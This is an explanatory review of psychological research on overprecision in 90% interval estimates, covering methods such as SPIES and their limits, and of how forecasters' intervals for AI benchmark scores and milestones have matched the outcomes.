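# Overprecision in interval estimates and in AI timeline forecasts

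## What overprecision is and how large it is

Overprecision is excessive certainty that one knows the truth. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, most people's ranges contain it much less than 90% of the time. Psychologists have measured this error since the late 1960s, first by asking students general-knowledge questions and later by asking professionals about their own fields. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined level of capability, so it is open to the same error.

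A 90% interval is a range that a person says has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The range is a statement of belief, whereas a confidence interval in sampling statistics is calculated from data using a formula. The ends of a 90% interval are its 0.05 and 0.95 fractiles. A fractile is a value with a stated probability that the truth lies below it. For example, someone whose 0.05 fractile for the length of the Nile is 3,000 km thinks there is a 5% chance that the river is shorter than that. The hit rate is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value, and a person is calibrated if their hit rate matches their stated confidence over many questions.

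One miss proves little, since a 90% interval ought to miss one time in ten. A string of misses is another matter. Suppose a calibrated person gives ten 90% intervals on unrelated questions. On average nine will contain the truth. The chance that seven or fewer do is about 7%, and the chance that five or fewer do is about 0.2%. Yet five in ten is close to what people usually score. (The questions have to be unrelated for this arithmetic to hold, because ten estimates that rest on one mistaken assumption can all fail together.)

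*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that researchers had called overconfidence. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her performance. If she thinks she came top when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision concerns only how narrowly she concentrates her probability around her answer. On hard quizzes, people overestimate their own scores but rank themselves too low, while on easy quizzes they underestimate their scores but rank themselves too high.

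Moore and Healy attribute the reversals to people's imperfect knowledge of scores rather than to vanity. A quiz taker who expected a score of *m* and has the impression of having scored *y* should guess α*m* + (1 − α)*y*, where α is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. If α is one half, someone who expected 5 and scored 3 will guess 4, and someone who expected 5 and scored 9 will guess 7. People know even less about how others did, so their guesses about others stay even closer to 5. Overprecision does not reverse in this way. Moore and Healy found that the wording of the question changed its degree but did not turn it into underprecision.

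### The first measurements

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, by Alpert and Raiffa, set the pattern for later work. It circulated as a draft from 1969 and was published in 1982. The subjects were students in Harvard Business School courses who already knew the basics of decision analysis. Each estimated ten uncertain quantities, including, as Block and Harper mention, total US egg production. For each quantity they gave five fractiles: 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and two extremes, which were defined differently for different subgroups.

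*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) tabulates the results using the surprise index, the percentage of true values that fall outside the most extreme fractiles a person gave.

| Extremes the students gave | Distributions | Surprise index | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.99 fractiles | 880 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.001 and 0.999 fractiles | 500 | 40% | 0.2% |
| "Minimum" and "maximum" possible values | 700 | 47% | not stated |
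| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | 700 | 38% | not stated |

The 98% intervals in the top row contained the true value 54% of the time. The familiar finding that 90% intervals contain the true value about half the time comes from later studies, since Alpert and Raiffa did not ask for 90% intervals.

The wording of the request made little difference. A 99.8% interval should miss a tenth as often as a 98% interval, but students asked for the wider interval missed 40% of the time, compared with 46% for those asked for the narrower one. The middle ranges were also too narrow. In two further groups, before any training, the range between the 0.25 and 0.75 fractiles held 33% of the true values when it should have held half. For a few subjects, Alpert and Raiffa fitted a smooth curve to the three middle fractiles and read the extremes off the curve, but no fewer true values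 fell outside those extremes.

Discouraged by these numbers, they tried training. Three new groups answered ten questions, received a long explanation of their results and the plea to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", and then answered ten more. In two of the groups, the surprise index for 98% intervals fell from 39% to 23%. In the third, which drew its students from other departments, it fell from 21% to 9%, still more than four times the 2% expected.

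Other experimenters soon got similar results. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that 20 to 50% of true values usually fell outside the 0.01 and 0.99 fractiles. Brown gave 31 people the historical record for each of 14 quantities, such as quarterly values of the consumer price index over eight years, and asked them to estimate its value at a later date. Their surprise index was 42%. On 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every surprise by using the lowest and highest values in the record as their extremes. Hession and McCarthy urged their subjects to check that the middle range held half of their probability. Most who checked then narrowed the range, and 47% of the true values fell outside the extremes.

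The size of the effect depends on the questions. Selvidge asked students about their fellow respondents, such as how many preferred Scotch to bourbon, and found surprise indices of 7 to 10%. Alpert and Raiffa's two questions of that type produced 17%, well below their average. People seem to do better when they can picture the population they are asked about.

Longer training helped more than Alpert and Raiffa's single round had. Schaefer and Borcherding reduced the surprise index from 39% to 12% over four sessions with extensive feedback. Pickhardt and Wallace had less success, reducing it from 32% to 20% in one group over five sessions and from 46% to 24% in another over six. Course credit for good performance made no difference. It is also unclear how well such learning transfers to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to assess probabilities and found that the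 improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Weather forecasters are the best evidence that people can give well-calibrated intervals. When Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature, 21% and 27% of the true values fell outside in two experiments, close to the ideal of 25%. Forecasters may do well because they make such estimates daily and learn the answer the next day. But not everyone who forecasts the weather is well calibrated. Staël von Holstein had 28 participants in a forecasting study spread probability over categories of temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimate from the results that about 30% of the outcomes fell outside the 98% range.

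More recent work mostly confirms the effect, though people sometimes give intervals that are too wide. In Moore and Schatz (2020), *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, 446 online workers guessed the weights of strangers from photographs. On average, they gave their guesses a 66% chance of being within ten pounds, but only 36% were. In a second study, participants gave 50% intervals for other strangers' weights and for the numbers on balls from a bingo cage. Those intervals contained the true value 69% and 66% of the time, respectively, so they were too wide.

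People may give much the same range whatever confidence level they are asked for. A range of fixed width would seem too wide for a 50% interval and far too narrow for a 98% interval. The small difference between Alpert and Raiffa's 98% and 99.8% groups fits this explanation, but it cannot be the full one, because their students' 50% intervals were also too narrow. The evidence for overprecision is strongest for intervals of 90% and above.

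### What expertise changes

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) tested whether people who know a subject give better intervals for it. The participants were 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone gave 90% intervals for the same 40 quantities, 20 about the university and 20 about the IT industry. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups could not be mistaken for effects of expertise. The instructions told participants to expect about four misses in 40.

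Both groups missed far more than four. On questions with percentages for answers, experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference too small to be reliable. On questions about quantities, the rates were 43% for experts and 36% for novices. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the novices' answers about the IT industry, where the true values averaged over 27 billion and the novices' ranges were too narrow for numbers of that size.

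The hit rates on the percentage questions were similar even though the experts knew more. The experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, which by itself would have raised their hit rate, but their ranges were also narrower, which lowered it, and the two effects nearly cancelled. For example, halving both the typical error and the width of the ranges leaves the hit rate unchanged.

An expert's interval is worth having because it is narrower and better centred than a novice's, but it is less likely to contain the true value than most people expect. McKenzie and colleagues described the task to 136 other students and asked them to predict the results. The students foresaw both of these advantages, but they expected experts' ranges to contain 75% of the true values, and the actual figure was 44%. Their prediction for novices, 48%, was much more accurate.

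McKenzie and colleagues review earlier studies that also found overprecision among professionals. Russo and Schoemaker questioned managers in advertising, petroleum and money management about their own industries, and the managers' 90% and 95% intervals typically contained the true value only 40 to 60% of the time. Russo and Schoemaker also describe a leading American manufacturer that planned a new factory's capacity around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand. Auditors estimating account balances did best, with 98% intervals that contained 93% of the true values. They had received detailed training in probability distributions and a chance to revise their answers, so their professional knowledge may not explain the result.

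### Why the ranges come out too narrow

Part of the shortfall can arise without bias, from random variation in interval width. Suppose someone's 90% intervals have the right width on average, but half are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide. If errors follow a bell curve, the narrow intervals contain the true value 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, so the overall hit rate is 79%. It falls below 90% because narrowing an interval loses more hits than widening it by the same amount gains. Even this much variation leaves the hit rate well above 50%, and random error turns out to be the smaller part of the explanation. Mostly, intervals are systematically too narrow for the accuracy of the information behind them, sometimes only 40% as wide as calibration would require.

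Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, propose that people narrow their ranges because a wide one is useless to a listener. For example, a forecast that inflation will be between 2% and 20% is very likely to be right but too vague to be useful. In an earlier experiment, they gave respondents two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300, and told them the answer was 159. Ninety percent said the narrow estimate was better, although it was wrong.

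Their 1997 experiments studied the people who produce the estimates. One group gave 95% intervals for 42 general-knowledge quantities, and only 43% of the intervals contained the true value. Another group answered the same questions as if a friend had asked them in casual conversation, being as precise or as coarse as felt comfortable. The first group's intervals were not significantly wider than the second's. Asking for 95% certainty seems to have had almost no effect, which makes sense if people were following the habits of ordinary conversation.

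Widening every interval by the same factor can be a poor correction for overprecision. From the same data, Yaniv and Foster calculated the factor by which each respondent would have had to widen every interval to catch 95% of the true values. The smallest factor was 5 and the median was 17. At the median factor, a person who put the US population at 200 to 260 million would have to give a range from below zero to 740 million. If errors had followed a bell curve, a hit rate of 43% would have required a factor of only about 3.5. The actual factors were so large because some answers were far off. In 5.5% of cases, the true value was more than ten interval widths from the midpoint.

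Still, a preference for informative answers is unlikely to be the only cause. People who narrowed their ranges just to be useful would expect many answers to fall outside them, and would bet that way. In a study by Pitz, reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, six people divided the possible values into three parts they considered equally likely. A few days later, they chose among bets on those parts and strongly preferred the middle one. The sample is very small, but these people seem to have believed in their narrow ranges.

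Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, offer an explanation of how people could sincerely believe in intervals that are too narrow. Someone who does not know the population of Burma recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries and treats their spread as the spread for all Asian countries. Even if the recalled figures are accurate and the countries fairly chosen, the person errs by not accounting for how small the sample is.

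A small sample tends to be less spread out than its population, and its centre usually differs from the population's. Hansson and colleagues calculate that if an interval meant to hold 50% of the population is based on four recalled cases, the too-small spread alone reduces its coverage to 39%, and the misplaced centre lowers that to 34%.

When an interval is meant to be certain to contain the answer, its hit rate can be found by counting. Suppose a person recalls *n* countries and uses the smallest and largest values as limits. The unknown country is equally likely to hold any rank among the *n* + 1, and it falls inside the limits unless it ranks first or last. The hit rate is therefore (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). With three recalled countries, the rate is one half, which is what Hansson and colleagues found when they simulated the process on 188 countries. A person would have to recall 19 countries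 to reach 90%.

That formula depends only on the number of recalled cases, not on how closely they resemble the target. An expert who recalls three very similar cases will give a narrower and better-centred range than a novice who recalls three loosely similar ones, but both will have the same hit rate. McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern in their percentage questions, although they did not design the experiment to test the sampling account.

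The account also predicts that people will judge the probability of a given interval much more accurately than they can construct one, because the proportion of a small sample that falls within fixed limits is a nearly unbiased estimate of that probability. Hansson and colleagues confirmed this with 40 students, and *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), by the same three psychologists, developed the model in full. Its weak point is the assumption that people work from so few cases, when they may have absorbed far more. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) defended this assumption with four experiments on single-number guesses. Participants sometimes guessed values that questioning showed they knew to be the least likely. This is easier to explain if people draw a few examples from memory when asked than if they consult the full distribution. A model with samples limited by short-term memory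 capacity predicted the data better than one with a large stored sample.

In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) asked people about quantities that vary across a known population, such as the daily commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker from Philadelphia. Respondents spread probability over bins covering the possible answers, a method called SPIES that usually produces less overprecision than asking for an interval. Because census data give the true distribution, the researchers could separate two kinds of uncertainty. Commutes differ from one worker to the next, and a respondent may be wrong about what commutes in Philadelphia are typically like.

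In three experiments, people's distributions were roughly as concentrated as the real ones. That would be right for someone who had seen the census figures, but anyone who has not should give a wider distribution, because its centre may be in the wrong place. The respondents did not do this, although they were aware that their knowledge was poor. Alpert and Raiffa had begged their students to admit what they did not know. If Soll and colleagues are right, most people would readily admit it, but do not know how much wider to make their ranges.

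## How the form of the question changes the interval

A questioner can ask for a 90% interval, which requires a person to choose two endpoints, or can name a range and ask how likely it is to contain the truth. Most people are far more overprecise when they choose the endpoints than when they judge a range that someone else has chosen. Both questions draw on the same beliefs, so a consistent person would reveal the same distribution either way.

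### Choosing a range and judging one

Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1975) compared the two kinds of question on 20 quantities, in a study that Lichtenstein and colleagues review. One group named the usual fractiles. Another saw five values for each quantity and gave probabilities, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. The share of true values that fell outside the 98% range was 34% for the group that named fractiles and only 5% for the group that gave probabilities, close to the ideal of 2%.

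Each group had only seven to nine members, and people may have got a clue to the answer from the five values. The rate of surprises also varied with how people expressed their uncertainty. It was also 5% for those who gave odds, but 20% for those who gave odds on a logarithmic scale.

People also distrust ranges that others have produced. In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005), one group produced 90% intervals, and other people judged those intervals less than 90% likely to be right. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which overconfidence almost vanished when people judged intervals instead of producing them, as the paper's naïve sampling account predicts.

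Winman and colleagues used this result to design a procedure called adaptive interval assessment. Suppose the aim is a 90% interval for a country's population. The questioner proposes 40 to 60 million, and the person gives that range a 60% chance of being right. Because 60% is too low, the questioner proposes a wider range, and keeps widening or narrowing it until the person's answer is 90%. The first range can surround the person's own guess, someone else's guess or a random number. The resulting intervals were less overprecise than those people produced directly, but the benefit did not carry over to other formats, and people's ranges were too narrow again when they went back to naming endpoints.

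Smaller changes to the question help a little. In Selvidge's study, students who gave their three middle fractiles before the extremes had 8% surprises, compared with 16% for those who gave the extremes first. Haran's doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, describes other attempts, such as asking for the lower and upper limits separately, or asking about a date three months ahead, then six months, then a year. These reduced overprecision modestly but never removed it.

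Judging preset ranges does not guarantee calibration either. Staël von Holstein's participants judged preset categories and were poorly calibrated. Murphy and Winkler tried both formats with nine weather forecasters, and the five who chose their own endpoints were better calibrated than the four who judged ranges of fixed width. Perhaps the format affects calibration less among people who make such forecasts every day.

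### The SPIES method

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, proposed a way to get an interval by asking people only for probabilities. In Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES, the questioner divides the whole range of possible answers into bins, with an open-ended bin at each end if the scale has no natural limits. The person gives each bin a probability, which may be zero, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. Haran and colleagues expected this to help because it makes people consider values they would not otherwise have thought of.

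An algorithm then turns the probabilities into a 90% interval. Suppose someone forecasting a day's high temperature gives 8% to the 50s Fahrenheit, 40% to the 60s, 30% to the 70s, 16% to the 80s and 6% to the 90s. The algorithm starts with the most likely bin, the 60s. Adding the 70s brings the total to 70%, and adding the 80s brings it to 86%. The 50s are the more likely of the two remaining neighbours, but adding the whole bin would bring the total to 94%, so the algorithm adds only the half next to the 60s. The 90% interval then runs from 55 to 90°F. If the bins on either side are equally likely, the algorithm adds part of each.

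The SPIES algorithm builds a 90% interval from as few bins as it can, so it does not necessarily exclude 5% of the probability at each end. If someone's probabilities fall steadily from the lowest bin to the highest, all of the excluded 10% lies at the top. A 90% SPIES interval can therefore differ a good deal from the range between the 0.05 and 0.95 fractiles when the distribution is lopsided. The same answers can also be used to calculate an interval for any other confidence level.

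In each of three experiments by Haran and colleagues, SPIES produced a higher hit rate than asking people for the endpoints of a 90% interval.

| What people estimated | People | Hit rate, endpoints | Hit rate, SPIES | Mean width, endpoints | Mean width, SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% | 23.6°F | 31.8°F |
| High temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% | not stated | 25.5 to 45.0°F, depending on the bins |
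| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% | 18.2 years | 36.3 years |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, every participant answered in three formats: a 90% interval, separate 0.05 and 0.95 fractiles, and SPIES with nine bins. In the Washington experiment, each person used one format, either an ordinary interval or one of four versions of SPIES. In the third experiment, participants estimated when 16 presidents of the 20th century first won election. They gave ordinary intervals for eight presidents and SPIES with ten decade-long bins for the other eight. Half the participants began with SPIES and half with ordinary intervals.

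The midpoints of SPIES intervals were not significantly closer to the truth than those of ordinary intervals in any of the experiments. SPIES intervals had higher hit rates because they were wider, and for the presidents they were twice as wide.

SPIES removed overprecision only in Pittsburgh, and that result is weak evidence of calibration. The actual temperatures on the forecast days were all between 67 and 73°F, so the 103 participants were answering almost the same question. If they had all given a range of 60 to 80°F, all would have been right, but that range would have missed every time in an unseasonable month. A hit rate near 90% may therefore reflect the weather more than the forecasters' calibration. The comparison between formats is more trustworthy, because all the formats were used to forecast the same weather.

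The Washington experiment has the same weakness, because all the actual temperatures were between 31 and 40°F. The scales are also a problem, because both were centred on 34.5°F, among the true values. Leaving out the open-ended bins, one ran from −15 to 84°F and the other from −65 to 134°F. Anyone who took the middle of the scale as a hint would have done well. Haran and colleagues recognised that the scale could be informative and designed the presidents experiment to meet the objection. Participants in both formats knew that the answers lay between 1900 and 1999, and the true years were spread across the century. In this experiment, the best of the three tests, SPIES intervals missed 23% of the time when they should have missed 10%.

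Width does not fully explain the advantage of SPIES. In Pittsburgh, its hit rate was 88%, compared with 74% for the fractile format, although the fractile ranges were slightly wider on average, at 33.2°F. Haran and colleagues point out that eight of the fractile estimates went beyond the limits that the algorithm set for SPIES, which raised the average width. The fractile ranges also varied almost twice as much in width. Such variation lowers the hit rate, so SPIES may have done better partly because it made people's ranges more alike.

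### How the bins shape the answer

The probabilities people state tend to change with how the range is divided into bins, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed that this happens because people start by giving every bin an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

A simple formula for the stated probability of a bin is *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*p*, where *n* is the number of bins, *p* is the probability the person believes the bin has, and *w* measures the pull towards equal shares. Suppose *w* is 0.3 and the person believes there is a 10% chance of a temperature above 80°F. For this same belief, the formula gives 22% if the only other bin is "80°F or below", and 10% if nine other bins cover the lower temperatures.

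The Washington experiment allows a rough test because its four versions of SPIES differed in bin width and in the range covered. Haran gives the full results.

| Bin width | Range covered | Bins, without the two open-ended ones | Mean width of 90% interval | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°F | 100°F | 20 | 25.5°F | 62% |
| 10°F | 100°F | 10 | 33.4°F | 81% |
| 10°F | 200°F | 20 | 33.5°F | 69% |
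| 20°F | 200°F | 10 | 45.0°F | 83% |

Doubling the range while keeping 10°F bins made no difference to the width of the intervals. That counts against the simplest version of the equal-shares idea, under which ten extra bins of absurd temperatures should have led people to move probability towards the extremes. Narrower bins, however, did produce narrower intervals. People with 20 bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, less than twice the 4.2 used by people with ten bins. They seem to have spread their probability over a few bins around their best guess, without fully allowing for how wide each bin was.

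The hit rates were 81% and 83% with ten bins and 62% and 69% with twenty. With only 92 people across the four versions, this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), but the effect on width is clear. A questioner could probably raise or lower the hit rate by changing the bins, without any change in what respondents know. All four versions had much higher hit rates than ordinary intervals, which contained the true temperature only 29% of the time.

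Bins can also make intervals too wide. In a later experiment, Haran showed people 100 numbers on a screen for two seconds and asked what share of them fell into each of ten bins, each 10 wide. The numbers clustered around the middle, and a range about 36 wide would have held 90% of them. The 90% intervals from SPIES averaged 84 wide and held 99% of the numbers. Someone who gave each bin 10% would have produced an interval 90 wide. Even people who saw the numbers for eight seconds gave intervals averaging 68 wide. The pull towards equal shares seems strong in this experiment, perhaps because people had little other information.

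A scale can also leave out the true value. Haran and colleagues describe an online calculator from Freddie Mac, the American mortgage company, which let users enter a yearly change in house prices only between 0 and 100%. Average prices then fell by as much as 12% in a year. Nobody using a SPIES scale with the same limits could express the right answer. Open-ended bins at the ends prevent this, but the algorithm must then give them an arbitrary width, which was 10°F in Pittsburgh.

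### Whether SPIES makes people less confident

The main challenge to SPIES comes from Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*. They suspected that people shown a row of bins feel obliged to assign some probability to most of them, including some they consider impossible. This would widen the interval without making the person any less sure of the answer.

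Suppose someone believes the truth must lie in four of ten bins, but gives each of the other six a token 2%. The four bins then hold only 88%, so the 90% interval must include a whole fifth bin, which the person believes cannot contain the truth. Hu and Simmons found signs of this in two experiments. Some participants first ticked every range that might contain the answer and then gave probabilities to all the ranges. More than 60% of them gave some probability to ranges they had left unticked.

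A more charitable reading of that result is that the bins made people reconsider ranges they had dismissed too quickly. Hu and Simmons tested whether SPIES changes people's confidence by measuring it the same way for everyone. In ten preregistered experiments, people predicted the results of American football and basketball games, or the percentage of other respondents with a given preference, such as Thanksgiving over Christmas. Some filled in bins, some gave a 90% interval, and some did neither. Everyone then rated their confidence in their best guess, and usually also stated the probability that it was within a few points of the truth.

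Filling in the bins usually raised people's confidence, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to do the opposite. Nine experiments included a comparison group that gave only a best guess. In eight of them, people who filled in bins gave themselves a higher chance of being right than the comparison group did, by 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The ninth showed no reliable difference. The increase was unwarranted because people were already too confident. In one football experiment, participants gave their guesses a 60% chance of being within five points of a team's score, but only 38% were. Filling in the bins before making a guess did not help either.

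Confidence probably rises because most people put more than half of their probability into the three bins nearest their guess, and seeing it concentrated there seems to reassure them. When Hu and Simmons asked people why their confidence had risen, most said the task had made their prediction look more likely or the alternatives less plausible. Ticking the possible ranges without giving probabilities lowered confidence slightly in one experiment and had no effect in two others.

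These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. In most of the experiments where Hu and Simmons could compare the two, SPIES again produced wider intervals than people stated directly. A person can become surer that the truth is close to their best guess and still leave more probability in the tails, which a 90% interval depends on. Someone who only wants a forecaster's range to contain the truth more often may still prefer SPIES, even if the forecaster doesn't believe in the extra width. But the extra width is then partly a product of the question's form, so it cannot be taken as a measure of the forecaster's doubt.

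Hu and Simmons also question whether intervals measure confidence at all. In one experiment, they let participants bet on their predictions. The width of a person's 90% interval was almost unrelated to whether that person would bet (correlations of −0.05 for stated intervals and −0.11 for SPIES). Simple ratings of confidence and stated probabilities predicted betting better, with correlations of at least 0.28.

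### Whether the benefit carries over

Jon Baron, quoted in the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), considers overprecision a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, though some psychological interventions might help a lot. The best evidence that SPIES is such an intervention would be an effect that lasts after people stop using its question format. The adaptive method had no such lasting effect.

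In the presidents experiment, making SPIES estimates first seemed to widen people's later ordinary intervals. People who gave ordinary 90% intervals first made them 15.6 years wide on average, while people who had already done eight SPIES estimates made them 20.8 years wide. Practice alone does not seem to explain the difference, since ordinary intervals did not widen over a run of eight. The intervals given after SPIES were still much narrower than the 36-year intervals that SPIES produced.

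Haran's dissertation followed this up with an experiment in which 155 people judged 100 briefly shown numbers. When people started by giving ranges meant to hold 90% of the numbers, the ranges held 64%. When they had used SPIES beforehand, the ranges held 76% if the numbers were the same as before and 79% if they were new. The improvement on new numbers suggests that people had not merely remembered more of what they had seen.

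Two further experiments found that the effect depends on the practice question. It appeared when the practice numbers clustered in the middle of the scale, but not when they were spread evenly. With clustered numbers, ranges given after SPIES practice contained 78% of the new numbers, compared with 57% after practice with ordinary intervals. The effect also appeared when people saw the practice numbers for two seconds, but not for half a second or eight seconds. Haran's explanation is that SPIES helps later estimates when people have to consider values they do not think they saw, which makes them doubt what they know. This would not happen if they knew the answer well or knew too little to have a belief to doubt. However, the experiments did not measure doubt, and they tested memory for numbers on a screen, which is quite different from forecasting.

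Hu and Simmons did not find the carryover in what they consider a cleaner test. Later users of SPIES have mostly used it to record beliefs, including in a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. Hu and Simmons recruited all their participants online from the general public, so it is unknown whether filling in bins would also make experts more confident.

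## How interval forecasts about AI, and by AI models, have fared

Forecasts of AI progress are harder to score than guesses about temperatures or election years, because the answers may be years away. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) asks readers about 30 questions about the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers give a probability for half of them, which are yes-or-no questions, and a 90% interval for the other half. Carlini, a computer scientist, offered to email respondents a reminder of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

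### Finding fault with intervals before the answer is known

When Carlini analysed the responses in 2025, many of the intervals were already bound to fail. On a question about competitive programming, no value lay inside more than half of the 90% intervals, so at least half of them will miss the answer, whatever it is.

Suppose four people forecast an AI system's score on a test, and their 90% intervals are 20–40, 35–55, 50–70 and 65–85. No score falls inside more than two of these intervals, so the group's hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the true score, cannot exceed 50%. In general, the hit rate cannot exceed the largest share of intervals that contain any one value. Narrow intervals scattered over a wide range overlap very little, so their maximum hit rate is low.

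A low ceiling on one question does not prove overprecision, because calibrated people sometimes miss together, for example when a group splits into two camps and one camp is wrong. Ceilings would have to be low on many questions to show it. A group's overall hit rate cannot exceed the average of its ceilings. If the ceiling were 50% on a fifth of the questions, the group could reach 90% only if nobody missed any of the others. If it were that low on more than a fifth, the group could not be calibrated.

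A high ceiling doesn't prove calibration either, since people who agree can all be wrong. When Carlini asked how many famous conjectures AI would prove, a common answer was zero. The number of proofs can only rise, so a range with an upper bound of zero is wrong as soon as AI proves one conjecture.

The mathematics results of 2026 make that answer look much too low. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that in the summer OpenAI set an internal model to work on ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, and published the solutions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof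 is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers.

Carlini's definition of an AI system excludes human input, so a strict judge might not count a proof that Alpöge and Claude found together. OpenAI's ten problems may fit the definition better, but they are less famous. Under any looser reading, every forecast with an upper bound of zero is already wrong.

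### Forecasts that have resolved

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews a contest that began in 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems. Two of these were MATH, which consists of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The forecasters gave full probability distributions, so the contest tested the width of their intervals as well as their central guesses.

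For June 2022, forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Scores on the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision, fell inside the intervals. A model called Minerva achieved the MATH score on the day the forecasts resolved. The record a day earlier was about 7%, so the MATH forecast would have looked too optimistic if it had resolved then.

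Wider intervals might have included the actual MMLU score but probably not the MATH score. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution could be, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the limit might have mattered for MMLU. On MATH, he had not used all the width allowed, and he thought the actual score of 50.3% would very likely have exceeded the 95th percentile of his forecast even if he could have drawn it freely. Another team, Samotsvety, had forecast MATH scores for 2026 with no limit on width, and the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

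A year later, the MMLU score again fell far outside Hypermind's distribution, but the MATH score fell inside. Steinhardt had also registered his own forecasts for 2023, and both scores fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as he did.

Steinhardt also examined a tournament that asked for forecasts of 2024 scores. In its first stage, "superforecasters", people with strong records on general questions, gave 55% as their 95th percentile for the MATH benchmark. The best score had already reached 69.6% in June 2023. In the final stage, the tournament's AI experts gave narrower ranges than the superforecasters, but their forecasts looked better because they expected faster progress and so centred their ranges better, as experts usually do.

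#### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their combined answers with events up to 2023 and found that their 90% intervals had failed only once. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

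That record is less impressive than it sounds. The survey asked for the years by which a milestone had a 10% and a 90% chance of being reached, so the range between those years should contain 80% of outcomes, not 90%. Only 11 of the 32 milestones had been reached when Alexander checked. For most of the others, the range still extended years into the future, so it could not yet have proved too early.

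Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and this time the intervals failed badly. Of the nine milestones that Alexander counted as reached, eight came before the researchers' range began. AI had already reached some of them by the time of the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers' median date for that milestone was 2027. Perhaps they found it odd to be asked about something already done and assumed they had misunderstood the question. That cannot explain their answers on five milestones that they expected to take between four and ten years, and that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed.

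Alexander suspects that the 2016 success was partly luck, because researchers may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the current date. Someone who always says "in about six years" will seem accurate if asked six years before the event, but not if asked again shortly before it. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between the zero years expected if researchers had a fixed date in mind and the six expected if they had a fixed number of years in mind.

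The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066 in the first survey and 2037 in the second, and both dates were too late.

#### Forecasts for 2025

The best recent evidence on interval width comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and most had some professional or academic experience in AI. Roughly a third of those who answered each question added an optional 80% interval to their forecast. Epoch AI, a research group, published the results.

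| What people forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Hit rate of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
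| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

In total, 702 of the 906 intervals (77%) contained the outcome. That is much closer to 80% than one would expect from the general-knowledge studies. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, and the hit rate for that question may be based on the old figure.

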